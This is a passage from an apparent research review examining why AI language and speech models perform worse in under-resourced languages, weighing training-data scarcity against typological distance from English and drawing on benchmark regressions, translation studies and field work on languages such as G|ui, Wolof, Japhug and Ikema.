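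All 15 languages have tens of millions of speakers, and only Swahili and Yoruba come from sub-Saharan Africa. Tests that include smaller languages are less current or harder to compare. *LAG-MMLU* (Etori, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models in Latvian and Giriama, a Bantu language of coastal Kenya, in March 2025. *How Well Do Large Language Models Understand Your Home Language?* (Shikwambane, 2026) reports a clear performance gap on AfroBench, which covers 64 African languages, and attributes the gap to uneven data.

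There seems to be no comparable public table for commercial speech recognition. *South African Voice AI Stumbles on Local Accents, Latency and Languages* (Whitehead, 2026) describes the difficulties of voice products in one country, but a press report can't replace error rates measured the same way across languages. Most measured comparisons, such as those of Whisper and XLS-R by Rouditchenko and colleagues, are of open models.

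### The World Bank's analysis

The World Bank's short analysis *How well does AI speak your language?* (August 2026) plots each language's number of speakers against its number of web addresses. English has nearly half of all addresses, while languages of low- and middle-income countries have few, even when hundreds of millions of people speak them. The World Bank concludes that AI models are often not accurate enough to be useful in those countries.

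Despite its title, the analysis infers poor performance from the scarcity of text and does not measure how well any model handles any language. A longer World Bank article that it links to, Mahler, Wang and Weber (2026), in *Inequalities in Use of and Exposure to Artificial Intelligence*, supports the same conclusion with a 2024 paper that predates all the current models in the table above.

Mahler and colleagues report that in May 2025, people in high-income countries visited ChatGPT nearly 50 times as often per internet user as people in low-income countries. Language is only one possible reason. In low-income countries, five gigabytes of mobile data cost more than 15 per cent of an average person's budget, and fewer than 5 per cent of people had basic digital skills in 2023. In *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries*, Misra, Zamir and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate the effect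 of language by controlling for socioeconomic and demographic differences. They estimate that in countries where under-resourced languages predominate, the share of people who use AI is about 20 per cent lower than it otherwise would be. That is a much smaller difference than the fiftyfold one, though the two measures are not directly comparable.

### Why data and distance are hard to separate

In 2022, Damián Blasi and colleagues documented systematic inequalities between languages in systems that newer ones have since replaced. Researchers have recently investigated what causes the inequalities that remain, usually by fitting a regression, a formula that estimates how much each factor contributes to a score when the others stay the same. The two factors relevant to this report are the amount of data in a language and its typological distance from English, which dominates most training data.

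The trouble is that languages far from English also tend to have less data. Suppose that four invented languages have these figures:

| Language | Web pages | Distance from English | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 billion | 0 | 90 |
| B | 100 million | 0.2 | 80 |
| C | 10 million | 0.4 | 70 |
| D | 1 million | 0.6 | 60 |

The scores fit a rule that a language loses 10 points for each tenfold drop in pages. They fit equally well a rule that it loses 5 points for each 0.1 of distance, or a mixture with half the loss from each. Further testing on these four languages would not show which rule is right. A fifth language with 1 million pages but a distance of only 0.2 would help, because the first rule predicts a score of 60 for it and the second predicts 80. Icelandic is roughly such a language. Japanese, which is far from English but has plenty of text, is a useful opposite case.

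Errors in the page counts can make a regression attribute one factor's effect to the other. Suppose that only pages matter, but a language-detection program wrongly labels 9 million pages as D, so that D seems to have 10 million, the same as C. The page counts now can't explain why D scores 10 points below C, but distance can, and it still fits the other three scores. A regression on these figures would therefore attribute the whole effect to distance. This could happen in practice, because mislabelled pages are common in the smallest languages.

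### School mathematics in 15 languages

For *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, Enevoldsen, Smart and colleagues (2026) chose 15 languages. Five are Germanic languages with very different amounts of text (English, German, Dutch, Danish and Icelandic), and the others are French, Italian, Russian, Ukrainian, Hindi, Marathi, Arabic, Chinese, Japanese and Estonian. Native speakers translated and adapted 100 school-level word problems, and a program varied the names and numbers to make 20 versions of each problem in each language, 30,000 in all. Since the arithmetic is the same in every language, differences in score should reflect the language.

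They ran 46 versions of open-weight models, some of them with reasoning both on and off, ranging from half a billion to 72 billion parameters. In simplified form, the regression is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = 1.77\,S + 0.77\,R + 0.67\,T - 0.25\,D + \dots$$

where $p$ is the probability of a correct answer, $S$ is the model's size, $R$ is the number of Common Crawl pages in the language, $T$ is 1 if reasoning is on and 0 if it is off, and $D$ is the distance from English on 103 features of grammar in URIEL. Size and pages are on logarithmic scales, and $S$, $R$ and $D$ are in standard deviations from the average. The dots stand for interactions between these factors and for allowances for individual models, languages and problems.

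By these coefficients, a model that gets half its answers right would get 85 per cent right if its size increased by one standard deviation (about 3.6 times as many parameters). It would instead get 68 per cent right with one standard deviation more data (about 7.3 times as many pages), 66 per cent with reasoning turned on, and 44 per cent with one standard deviation more distance. The effect of distance was statistically significant but about a third as large as that of data.

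Enevoldsen and colleagues also express a language's disadvantage as a difference in model size. A 32-billion-parameter model does about as well in Marathi as a 10-billion-parameter model does in English. This comparison does not show how adding Marathi text to a given model's training data would affect its performance.

Larger models depend less on the amount of data. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 answered 31.9 per cent of the Marathi problems correctly at 7 billion parameters and 80.2 per cent at 72 billion, while its English score rose only from 92.1 to 97.5. Turning on reasoning had a similar effect, raising the Marathi score of a 9-billion-parameter model from the newer Qwen 3.5 family from 50.6 to 73.6 per cent. The gap between Marathi and English narrows partly because English scores are already close to 100. When Enevoldsen and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the 20 models that scored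 below 90 per cent in English, the interaction between model size and amount of data shrank by about 30 per cent but remained significant.

Model size did not change the effect of distance, and the small benefit of reasoning for distant languages disappeared in some versions of the analysis. Enevoldsen and colleagues conclude that size and reasoning have little or no effect on typologically distant languages. That is true of the regression coefficient, but users of more accurate models would still see a smaller gap. A distance penalty of 0.25 lowers a model's accuracy by about 6 points if it is right half the time, but by only 1.3 points if it is right 95 per cent of the time.

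The estimate for distance also covers more than grammar. Distance had a correlation of 0.8 with the average number of tokens that models need for the same text, so most of the penalty could come from tokenizers and little from word order or endings. Enevoldsen and colleagues found that it made no difference whether a model split a language into more pieces than other models did. Tokenizers could still be the cause, because this comparison leaves out the difficulties they all share. Adding the writing system to the regression barely changed the estimate for distance.

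The study contains 69,000 model-and-problem combinations but only 15 languages, so it has only 15 values each for data and distance. Eleven of the languages are Indo-European and none comes from sub-Saharan Africa or the Americas, which limits what the study can show about narrowness. When the researchers left a language out of the fitting, the formula still predicted its average difficulty well, with an error of 3.2 points. But accurate prediction doesn't show which factor is responsible, because different explanations can predict the same scores, as the three rules for the invented languages do. The formula was much worse at predicting which models would do badly in a given language. For example, several large models did much worse in Estonian than it predicted.

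Some of the gap between languages reflects answer formatting more than mathematics. Models were told to put the final answer in a box, which they did 94.5 per cent of the time in German and 77.1 per cent in Marathi. The scoring program marked an answer wrong if it couldn't find it in the expected format. Models also had some trouble picking out the right numbers from a problem in languages with less text, but the amount of text had more than twice as large an effect on the final answer, so errors built up over the course of the solution.

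### Translation

Hirak, Jumelet and Bisazza (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation*, covered more languages and used more specific measures of structure. They tested two translation systems on FLORES+, a set of sentences in over 200 languages. One was Meta's NLLB-200, which translates among 202 languages, and the other was Tower+, a language model further trained on translation in 22 languages. Their regression covered 364 language pairs, from seven source languages into 52 target languages.

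Each translation's chrF++ score, from 0 to 100, measures how many short sequences of characters and words it shares with a human translation. The table shows each factor's estimated effect in chrF++ points. For continuous factors, this is the effect of an increase of one standard deviation. Asterisks mark statistically significant effects.

| Factor | NLLB-200 | Tower+ |
|---|---|---|
| Tower+ officially supports the target language | – | +15.2* |
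| Source and target share a script | +5.7* | +10.4* |
| More web text in the target language | +3.3* | +6.3* |
| Source and target are less closely related | −1.2* | 0.0 |
| Target language has more varied word forms | −0.7 | −2.0* |
| Target language is more strongly head-final | −2.6* | −3.1* |

A head-final language puts the main word of a phrase last, as Japanese does when it places the verb after its object. Head-finality had a clear effect in both systems, and it is more informative than general distance from English because it is a specific property of the target language. The effect also fits Bender's warning about word order, since both systems generate text from left to right and may have to commit to the rest of a sentence before they reach the verb.

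The structural factors explained less of the variation than data and script did. Hirak and colleagues added them to the regression last, so they were credited only with variation that the other factors had left unexplained. Kinship, word forms and head-finality together raised the explained variation from 33 to 40 per cent for NLLB-200 and from 67 to 71 per cent for Tower+. Adding structure last normally avoids giving it too much credit, but not if the measure of data is wrong, as it was for language D.

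Each target language appears seven times in the 364 pairs, once for each source language. The evidence on the structure of target languages is therefore closer to 52 observations than to 364, and the significance tests probably overstate its strength. Scores are also not strictly comparable across languages, because a measure based on shared characters behaves differently in a language with long words than in one with short words. Hirak and colleagues chose this measure because the newer ones rely on neural networks that are unreliable in under-resourced languages.

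They also examined beam search, which both systems use to choose their output. It builds a translation token by token, keeping a fixed number of the most probable partial translations at each step. When the researchers raised this number from one to seven, NLLB-200 produced translations with higher model probability, and the gains were larger in head-final languages and those with varied word forms. Gains in chrF++ did not follow the same pattern. The probability gains suggest that a narrow search suits some language structures worse than others, which would be a fault in the search method that more training data would not fix.

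Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Why do Large Language Models Fail in Low-resource Translation?*, measured the share of a model's vocabulary used in each language, as a stand-in for the amount of training data in that language. They ran 3,000 sentences per language through each model's tokenizer and divided the number of distinct tokens by the vocabulary size. For Arabic in one small Qwen model, this "token activation rate" is 2,469 out of 151,669, or 1.6 per cent. The study covers 15 systems and 22 language pairs.

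Translation quality correlated significantly with the activation rates of the source and target languages together in 14 of the 15 model versions, with coefficients between 0.47 and 0.72. It correlated negatively with the syntactic distance between the two languages in all 15 versions, with coefficients from −0.18 to −0.59, but only five of these correlations were significant. With 22 language pairs, a correlation must have a magnitude of about 0.42 to be statistically significant.

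Qian and Scherrer claim only correlations. They tested the factors one at a time, so their results can't show whether the distance between languages matters once the amount of data is fixed. They became interested in distance because Chinese-to-French translation scored lower than French-to-Italian, although all three languages have plenty of text. But the French–Italian sentences probably come from their corpus of Swiss government texts and the Chinese–French ones from TED talks, and official prose may be easier to translate than speech.

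### What models know about grammar

*Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (Arčon, Klemen and colleagues, 2026) asks models about languages instead of testing them in those languages. It turns the 192 features of WALS into multiple-choice questions, such as whether a language has one word for both "hand" and "arm". It puts these to GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3 for every language with a recorded answer, up to 2,660 languages.

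GPT-4o was right 36.7 per cent of the time, better than guessing (23.4 per cent) but worse than always choosing the most common answer to each question (53.9 per cent). The other two models did worse than GPT-4o. In a sample of 100 varied languages, GPT-4o was right about 70 per cent of the time for English and Hebrew and 25 per cent for Maricopa, a Native American language of Arizona. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these scores don't describe current models.

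Arčon and colleagues then trained a program to predict from eight factors whether accuracy in each language in that sample was high, middling or low. The size of the language's Wikipedia was the most useful factor for all three models, followed by a general rating of its digital resources. Typological distance from English came third, with a weight of about 0.10, compared with 0.14 to 0.15 for Wikipedia size. Language family came last, at 0.03 or less.

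That ranking is weaker evidence than it looks. Four of the eight factors measure some form of digital presence, so the weight of data is split among them and is probably larger in total than any one of them suggests. Language family has a low weight partly because the compilers of WALS designed the sample to include as many families as possible. If most families appear only once or twice, the program can't learn much from them.

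The result for distance has another possible explanation. A model that knows nothing about a language may answer as if the language were English, and those answers will be right more often for languages that resemble English. The distances come from lang2vec, which draws on WALS, the source of the correct answers, so similarity to English could raise the score without any knowledge of the language.

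### Guesses about training data

The amount of training text in each language was known for only a few open models, so each study in this group used a substitute. Enevoldsen and colleagues counted Common Crawl pages, Arčon and colleagues counted Wikipedia articles, and Hirak and colleagues used the amount of text in GlotCC, a corpus built from Common Crawl. Hirak and colleagues first tried to reconstruct the real proportions for NLLB-200, whose developers published much about its data, but gave up because important details were missing.

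A language's web page count is the same for every model, although developers mix their training data differently. Ai2's OLMo 2 was trained on text that was about 90 per cent English. At 32 billion parameters, it scored 90.1 per cent on the mathematics test in English and averaged 57.5 per cent in the other languages. Qwen 2.5, at the same size, scored 97.4 and 88.5 per cent. Because the page counts are identical for both models, the regression can only treat this difference as specific to the models. Apertus, trained on about 40 per cent English text, did better in other languages than in English. However, its 70-billion-parameter version scored only 22.7 per cent in English, against about 75 expected for its size, so something other than the data mix probably went wrong.

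Qian and Scherrer checked their substitute measure, token use, against two models with published shares of training data. In BLOOMZ, the rank correlation between the two was 0.77, so token use puts languages in roughly the right order, but it badly understates the differences between them. English had 430 times as much data as Gujarati but used only 1.6 times as much of the vocabulary. The proportions they list for EuroLLM add up to more than 100 per cent, which suggests that even published figures can be hard to interpret.

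### Tests translated from English

The MMLU versions, the mathematics problems and FLORES+ are translations from English. Translation makes comparison possible by giving every language the same content, but it can also make scores too high or too low.

A poor translation makes a question harder or impossible to answer, and poor translations are more likely in under-resourced languages. Enevoldsen and colleagues compared machine-translated Icelandic problems with versions that native speakers corrected, and found that average scores differed by more than a percentage point. In a study that relies on machine translation, researchers could mistake translation errors for a weakness of the model.

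Translated tests can also be too easy because they keep features of the English original. Enevoldsen and colleagues cite earlier work which found that leaving English units in translated problems inflated scores, so they replaced units, currencies and names with local ones. They also converted the English problems to metric units and found that average scores stayed within one point, so the units do not explain the gap. Sentence structure is harder to localise. A translated sentence may follow the order and phrasing of its English original more closely than a sentence a Marathi speaker would write unprompted. If that makes the text easier for a model trained mostly on English, translated tests understate the effect of typological distance.

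Avoiding English altogether is difficult. Qian and Scherrer say that no English was involved in constructing the datasets for their ten language pairs without English. But one of those datasets consists of TED talks, most of which are given in English, so both sides of a pair such as Arabic and Hebrew are probably translations of the same English talk.

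## Field studies of individual under-resourced languages

Studies of one or two languages are narrower than comparisons across dozens, but they use recordings of people telling stories or sending messages in their own language, and researchers can ask a speaker or linguist whether the output is useful. Most of these studies concern speech, since many under-resourced languages have little written text.

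### Clicks in G|ui and West !Xoon

Clicks are a useful test of whether models pre-trained on a narrow set of languages can handle unfamiliar sounds, because they are rare in XLS-R's pre-training audio, where Zulu is the only click language. In *Pretrained self-supervised speech models can recognize unseen consonants*, Taguchi, Le Ferrand and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on two southern African languages from separate families. G|ui, which probably has fewer than 1,000 fluent speakers in Botswana, has about 90 consonants. Of these, 52 are clicks, which combine four basic clicks with 13 ways of releasing or accompanying them. West !Xoon, spoken in Botswana and Namibia, has 43 clicks, including one made with the lips.

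Taguchi and colleagues had 5.7 hours of G|ui folktales and personal stories, recorded outdoors, and 1.8 hours of West !Xoon that linguists had elicited. Of the seven models they tested, five were wav2vec 2.0 models pre-trained on between 53 and more than 1,400 languages, and two were HuBERT models pre-trained only on English. They fine-tuned each model on most of the recordings, then compared its error rates on clicks and on other sounds in the remaining recordings. They treated a click and its accompaniment as one phoneme, so getting the click right but the accompaniment wrong counted as an error.

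Every model made fewer errors on clicks than on other sounds. The English-only HuBERT models did best in both G|ui and West !Xoon, and increasing the number of pre-training languages from 53 to more than 1,400 brought no consistent gain. If the concern about narrowness held in its simple form, models would make the most errors on sounds missing from pre-training, and fewer errors as developers added languages. Pre-training on Zulu can't explain the low error rate on clicks, because the HuBERT models were not pre-trained on it, and the palatal click in both languages occurs in neither Zulu nor Xhosa.

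Clicks may be an unusually easy case, though. Taguchi and colleagues cite phonetic research in which listeners identified clicks more reliably than other consonants. A rare sound that closely resembles a common one would be a harder test. The comparison also covers only sounds within a language, so it can't show how much better a model would do after pre-training on many click languages.

Taguchi and colleagues also took a model pre-trained on more than 1,400 languages, froze its weights, and trained only small added layers, called adapters. Its phoneme error rate in G|ui was nearly double the rate it reached when its weights were fine-tuned. Pre-training had therefore not prepared the model to transcribe G|ui without further changes, and fine-tuning on about five hours of transcribed speech supplied much of what was missing. The paper reports only the overall rate for the frozen model, so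 it is unclear whether the error rate rose more for clicks than for other sounds.

The statistical test adds little. Taguchi and colleagues report a probability of 0.016 that the advantage for clicks arose by chance. If each of seven models were equally likely to favour clicks or other sounds, the probability that all seven would agree in one direction or the other is

$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^7 = 0.016$$

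so this is simply the value that seven out of seven must give. The models also learned from the same recordings, and several share a design and much of their pre-training audio, so they are not seven independent trials.

Both languages have tone, but some transcripts marked it and others did not, so the researchers deleted all the tone marks. The study therefore provides no evidence about tone. Probes had found that models pre-trained on non-tonal languages represent tone somewhat less well. Vowels had relatively high error rates in both languages. Many of the mistakes confused short vowels with long ones, or oral vowels with nasal ones.

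### English, African and Wolof pre-training

In Wolof, a language of Senegal, English pre-training also beat pre-training on African languages, which seemed a better match. Sy, Doucouré and colleagues (2025), in *Speech Language Models for Under-Represented Languages*, collected 1.4 terabytes of Wolof audio from public websites, favouring spontaneous speech, and kept 860 hours of good quality. They used it to continue the pre-training of a small HuBERT model that had learned from 960 hours of English audiobooks. They compared this model with the original English one and with the HuBERT model that Caubrière and Gauthier had pre-trained on African languages, after fine-tuning all three on 98 hours of transcribed Wolof.

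The English model had a word error rate (WER) of 39.5 per cent and the African model 41.1. Adding the 860 hours of Wolof to the English model lowered its WER to 35.7. Only about 65 of the African model's 65,000 hours (0.1 per cent) were Wolof, so a modest amount of speech in the target language helped more than far more speech in other African languages.

The small gap between the English and African models is harder to interpret. Sy and colleagues suspect that the African model was not trained for long enough. They chose the English model partly because its licence let them release the result freely, and they did not try adding Wolof to the African one, so their experiment does not show which of the two is the better starting point.

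Written Wolof reduced the word error rate (WER) even more than the extra audio did. When Sy and colleagues connected their recogniser to a language model further trained on Wolof text and translations, the WER fell to 29.1 per cent. Wolof has no standardised spelling, which probably inflates all these rates.

### Draft transcripts for linguists

Linguists who document endangered languages record far more speech than they can transcribe. Transcribing one hour of speech in a newly documented language can take up to 50 hours, according to an estimate cited in *Breaking the Transcription Bottleneck* (Liang and Levow, 2025). An automatic draft saves time if correcting it is quicker than transcribing from scratch. A common rule of thumb is that this requires a word error rate (WER) no higher than 20 to 30 per cent (San, Bartelds and colleagues, 2023, *Leveraging supplementary text data to kick-start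 automatic speech recognition system development*).

The results below come from fine-tuning XLS-R or its predecessor XLSR-53 without a separate language model. San and colleagues ran the four ten-minute experiments and cite earlier work for the Cook Islands Māori figure.

| Language | Transcribed speech for fine-tuning | CER | WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japhug (China) | 10 hours | 7.4 | 18.5 |
| Cook Islands Māori | 4 hours | – | 22.9 |
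| Ikema (Japan) | 5 hours | 14.8 | 65.0 |
| Gronings (Netherlands) | 10 minutes | 11.3 | 44.0 |
| Frisian (Netherlands) | 10 minutes | 18.3 | 53.1 |
| Besemah (Indonesia) | 10 minutes | 21.2 | 62.1 |
| Nasal (Indonesia) | 10 minutes | 25.5 | 70.7 |

With ten minutes of transcribed speech, XLS-R did better on the two Germanic languages, Gronings and Frisian, than on the two Malayo-Polynesian ones, Besemah and Nasal. Typological narrowness would predict this gap, since XLS-R learned from tens of thousands of hours of Germanic speech. But the kind of speech could also explain it, because the Besemah and Nasal recordings are informal conversations, while the Gronings ones include a good deal of reading aloud and the Frisian ones are mainly radio and news.

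San and colleagues also tried using text to make up for the lack of transcripts. A language model built from 80,000 words lowered the WER to 34.9 per cent in Gronings and 43.0 in Frisian. For Besemah and Nasal they had only lists of about 9,500 words. Restricting the output to those words made no difference in Besemah and raised the WER in Nasal to 75.1 per cent, because the system replaced words that were not on the list with wrong ones. Languages with almost no text therefore need more transcribed speech before a recogniser becomes useful.

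The Japhug results come from Guillaume, Wisniewski and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning pre-trained models for Automatic Speech Recognition*. Fine-tuning on two hours of transcripts already gave a character error rate (CER) of 12.5 per cent. As a test of usefulness, Guillaume Jacques, the linguist who had produced the training transcripts, corrected the system's draft of a two-minute recording that he had not yet transcribed. Apart from punctuation, which the system did not produce, he changed only 1.9 per cent of the characters, and he described the effort as very low. The researchers think that the measured CER of 7.4 per cent overstates the work of correction because linguists settle many spellings from context, not from the sound alone. Someone correcting a draft may also accept spellings that he would not have typed himself. The test covered only 236 words and one expert.

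They then found the result hard to reproduce. In 91 further training runs on three hours of Japhug, with different settings, the CER on held-out recordings ranged from 8.8 to 28.8 per cent, and only six runs got below 12. The held-out CER was also a poor guide to how much correction a new transcript would need. The transcript of Jacques's text from the run that scored 8.8 per cent needed corrections to 6.8 per cent of its characters, while the transcript from a run that scored 13.9 needed only 4.5. A linguist with enough computing resources for only one run could not tell whether it was a good one.

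Ikema, a language of the Miyako Islands in southern Japan, has about 1,300 speakers, most of them over 60. In *Automatic Speech Recognition for Documenting Endangered Languages*, Taguchi, Takubo and Chiang (2026) timed two people who transcribe it. Each transcribed one half of a recording from scratch and corrected an automatic draft of the other half, with the halves swapped between them. The draft cut the time of an expert with 19 years' experience by 16 per cent, from 11 minutes 36 seconds to 9 minutes 43 seconds, and that of a learner by 19 per cent, from 30 minutes 49 seconds to 25 minutes. However, each half contained less than two minutes of speech.

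The draft differed from the two finished human transcripts in 25 to 30 per cent of characters, but those transcripts also differed from each other in 17 per cent of characters and 46 per cent of words. For example, one person wrote *umatti* ("coming here") as one word and the other wrote it as two. Disagreements like this also explain how Ikema can have a character error rate (CER) of 15 per cent and a word error rate (WER) of 65 per cent. The 20-to-30 per cent rule would have ruled out the Ikema system, even though it saved both of its users time.

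Liang and Levow compared XLS-R with a version of Meta's 1,000-language system that developers had already fine-tuned for transcription. They tested both under the same conditions on five languages, with between ten minutes and two hours of transcribed fieldwork recordings in each: Cicipu (Nigeria), Mocho' (Mexico), Toratán (Indonesia), Ulwa (Papua New Guinea) and Upper Napo Kichwa (Ecuador). Meta's system did better with less than an hour of transcribed recordings, and XLS-R caught up at about an hour. The two systems differ in size and earlier fine-tuning as well as in languages, so the early lead of Meta's system is weak evidence that training on more languages helps.

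Cicipu was the hardest of the five languages. With ten minutes of training data, XLS-R got nearly all the characters wrong. Cicipu has four tones, nasal vowels, and long and short versions of both vowels and consonants, and its spelling marks all of these, so the transcripts contain 93 different characters. Even with two hours of data, XLS-R often left out the marks for nasal vowels and chose the wrong tone mark. Liang and Levow's table gives a tone error rate of about 20 per cent, but their text gives 30 to 38 per cent, so it is unclear how often the tones were wrong.

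Too little variety in pre-training could explain the tone errors, since XLS-R was pre-trained on little speech in tonal languages. It is a poor explanation for the length and nasality errors, which also appeared in the click languages, because XLS-R was pre-trained on thousands of hours of Finnish, which distinguishes long from short vowels, and of French and Portuguese, which have nasal vowels. The more likely cause is that these distinctions are slight and a model needs many examples to learn how a particular spelling marks them.

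A linguist starting from nothing also has to decide which recordings to transcribe first. Mahmudi, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Easper*, simulated this choice with already transcribed recordings in three languages of Vanuatu: almost 14 hours of Bislama, almost 15 of Nafsan and one of Nguna. They fine-tuned a small Whisper model on one session after another, in different orders. Starting with the cleanest recordings did not work especially well. The best order usually began with sessions that scored highest on

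$$\frac{\text{number of words}}{\text{number of different words} \times \text{duration}}$$

and Mahmudi and colleagues conclude that the model already copes with noise, and mostly lacks the vocabulary and spelling of the new language. They recommend starting with repetitive stories.

However, their formula favours short sessions. A one-minute session with 100 words, 60 of them different, scores 1.67. A ten-minute session with 1,000 words, 350 of them different, scores only 0.29, even though it repeats its words more. For the same number of minutes, the model therefore gets more sessions, perhaps with more speakers and topics, and that variety could be the real source of the gain.

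### Finding words without transcribing them

When a language has no settled spelling or too few transcripts for fine-tuning, researchers can search its recordings directly. Someone records a word, and a program compares it with each part of the archive, stretching or compressing the recording to allow for different speaking speeds, then lists the closest matches. *Leveraging pre-trained representations to improve access to untranscribed speech from endangered languages* (San, Bartelds and colleagues, 2021) applied this method to seven Australian Aboriginal languages, using representations from wav2vec 2.0 models to compare the sounds. Unlike the click study, which trained its models on hours of transcripts, this search used the pre-trained representations without fine-tuning.

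The English-only model did significantly better than XLSR-53, which was pre-trained on 53 languages, on four of the eight Australian sets of recordings, and the two did not differ significantly on the rest. Both were usually much better than older methods. On the two hardest sets, where the person who recorded the search word was not a speaker in the archive, the English model raised the search score from about 0.27 to between 0.42 and 0.52, where 1 is perfect.

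The English model often failed to separate sounds that English does not distinguish, such as an *n* made with the tongue tip behind the teeth and one made with the tip curled back, which are distinct in many Australian languages. A search for the Kaytetye word for "medicinal sap" returned the word for "to sit", which has a similar sequence of vowels, nasals and stops. Pre-training on one language can thus leave a model poor at separating sounds that the language does not distinguish. Pre-training on many languages did not solve the problem, as the representations of Kaytetye consonants overlapped even more in the 53-language model.

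### What these studies can't establish

Like most of the speech experiments, these field studies compare models that differ in more than their pre-training languages. When HuBERT does better than XLS-R on G|ui, the cause could be its training method, its audiobook training data or its pre-training languages. Single-language studies also can't separate the effect of a language's structure from the effects of its spelling, its speakers or the microphone used.

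The languages in published studies are also unusual in how much recorded speech they have. Japhug has 32 hours of freely available transcribed speech, but Guillaume and colleagues point out that only 44 of the 197 languages in the same archive have more than one hour of recordings. The tests also often use the speakers on whom the model trained. One man provided most of the Ikema recordings, and Liang and Levow warn that their own figures may be too favourable for this reason. Such tests suit a linguist who works with the same few people for years, but a voice tool for a whole community has to work for people whose speech it was not trained on. *Enabling Interactive Transcription in an Indigenous Community* (2020) makes the same distinction, noting that a few hours of transcripts can be enough for a single speaker but that a system for any speaker needs far more.

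### Effects that speakers and fieldworkers describe

Speakers face some problems before any recogniser is involved. Hirosi Nakagawa, a phonetician and co-author of the click study, told his colleagues that video-call programs sometimes suppress clicks as background noise. This is one specialist's observation, without measurements. If it is common, a G|ui speaker could lose consonants on a call even if the transcription software were perfect.

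*Opportunities and Challenges of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems for Low-Resource Language Speakers* (Reitmaier, Wallington and colleagues, 2022) gives the fullest account of users' experience. The researchers worked with isiXhosa speakers in Langa, a township of Cape Town, and Marathi speakers in Dharavi, a poor and crowded district of Mumbai. People in both places relied on WhatsApp voice messages, partly because they didn't have to type and could include relatives who can't read. But old messages are hard to find, and people can't always play them aloud in public, so the researchers built an app that transcribes the messages.

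Reitmaier and colleagues' app had a word error rate of 87.5 per cent and a character error rate of 40.7 per cent in isiXhosa, so a user would have had to rewrite nearly everything. These results are not evidence about pre-training, because the system did not use a pre-trained speech model. The researchers trained it on 50 hours of people reading aloud, while real messages are fast and mix in English. The app sometimes produced English words where the speaker had used none, but participants still wanted it to handle both languages because they use both when they talk.

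The figures are also rough, because they come from less than five minutes of speech. The team had collected 25 minutes, but found that the first transcripts left out repetitions and restarts, and had time to redo only part of them. The Marathi system, which had won a competition, had a much better reported WER of 15.8 per cent. A teacher who was receiving many voice messages from pupils asked to keep the app. Other users noticed that it missed less common words, and one found that it worked perfectly if he spoke slowly and clearly, so he was adapting his speech to the software.

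Demand for a language also depends on the task. In Langa, 11 of 12 participants preferred English for setting reminders, and one said that using isiXhosa would mean "I'm still living in the past". Most of them used isiXhosa in voice messages, though. The number of speakers therefore doesn't show which tools people want in their first language, and Reitmaier and colleagues nearly built the wrong one, an isiXhosa reminder app.

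Even an accurate speech recogniser may write in a spelling or script that does not suit its intended users. *Spoken Term Detection Methods for Sparse Transcription in Very Low-resource Settings* (2021) reports that even where an Aboriginal language has an official spelling, local people do not use it widely. Some Ikema speakers find the Japanese-based script of the training transcripts hard to read, and Taguchi and colleagues say they do not want to impose it on the community.

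Fieldworkers mostly describe practical obstacles. Fine-tuning takes programming skills and powerful graphics processors, so Mahmudi and colleagues built Easper, which fine-tunes models using the annotation files linguists already keep. It trains the model on a free cloud service and produces draft transcriptions on an ordinary laptop without an internet connection. But Taguchi, Takubo and Chiang cite a 2021 study by Prud'hommeaux and others in which members of some speaker communities preferred to transcribe without automatic help.

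### Control over recordings

Communities may also want to decide who hears their recordings. In the early 1970s Jimmie Barker, the last first-language speaker of Muruwari, an Aboriginal language of New South Wales, recorded 136 hours of words and explanations. His grandson Roy Barker, the custodian, listens to each recording to decide whether to open it to everyone, only to the Muruwari community, or only to the family. He reviewed about 40 hours in four years, so the rest could take nearly a decade.

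San, Bartelds and colleagues (2022), in *Automated speech tools for helping communities process restricted-access corpora*, worked with Roy Barker to make notes faster on recordings of his grandfather, Jimmie Barker. They transcribed only the English in which Jimmie discussed Muruwari, so that Roy could skim the text and judge what a recording contained. This cut the time needed to produce corrected notes for a 30-minute recording by 20 per cent, from 2.95 hours to 2.36.

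An existing language-identification program labelled 15 per cent of Jimmie Barker's English utterances as Welsh and only 10 per cent as English, even though English is the best-resourced language. This fits Bender's warning that a model trained on some speakers of a language may fail on others. Ten examples each of his English and his Muruwari were enough to train a classifier that separated the two fairly well. Fine-tuning the transcription model on his voice lowered its error rate but did not make correcting its output noticeably faster.

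*Supporting SENCOTEN Language Documentation Efforts with Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) describes a prototype built with the community that speaks SENĆOŦEN, an Indigenous language of western Canada, and reports that many more steps and protocols must follow before it can support the community's own language work. Communities can also be the main producers of data. Manx speakers have published more than 300 hours of lessons, podcasts and interviews, according to *How I Built ASR for Endangered Languages with a Spoken Dictionary* (2025), though endangered languages almost never have recordings with sentence-by-sentence transcripts.

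Reitmaier and colleagues quote the linguist Steven Bird's 2020 paper *Decolonising Speech and Language Technology*, in which he asks researchers to "take seriously the sovereignty of local people over their data". They argue for using what speakers choose to offer instead of collecting speech from the web, and they kept users' messages private even from themselves. This approach can yield much less data. Reitmaier and colleagues got only minutes of usable isiXhosa from their workshops, while Sy and colleagues collected 860 hours of Wolof from the web. The G|ui recordings also remain private, because they contain personal information and the speakers have not fully agreed to a public release, so for now other developers can't add them to a pre-training corpus.

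## Attempts to broaden the languages in pre-training

If typological narrowness in pre-training harms under-resourced languages, adding many kinds of language should reduce the harm, with the largest gains in languages that resemble the new ones. Meta has made two large attempts to widen the language coverage of speech models. Both papers contain comparisons that come close to testing this idea, though neither attempt was designed to do so.

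### From 128 to 1,406 languages

Meta's Massively Multilingual Speech project (MMS), which Pratap and colleagues described in 2023, added its New Testament readings to the kinds of audio that XLS-R had learned from. This multiplied the number of languages by eleven but raised the total number of hours by only about an eighth, so the two models differ mainly in their range of languages. Pratap and colleagues fine-tuned both on the same transcribed readings and tested them on 61 languages from FLEURS. MMS had a character error rate (CER) 0.6 points lower than XLS-R at 300 million parameters and 0.7 points lower at one billion. Enlarging either model from 300 million parameters to one billion lowered the CER by at least 3.0 points, over four times as much as adding languages did.

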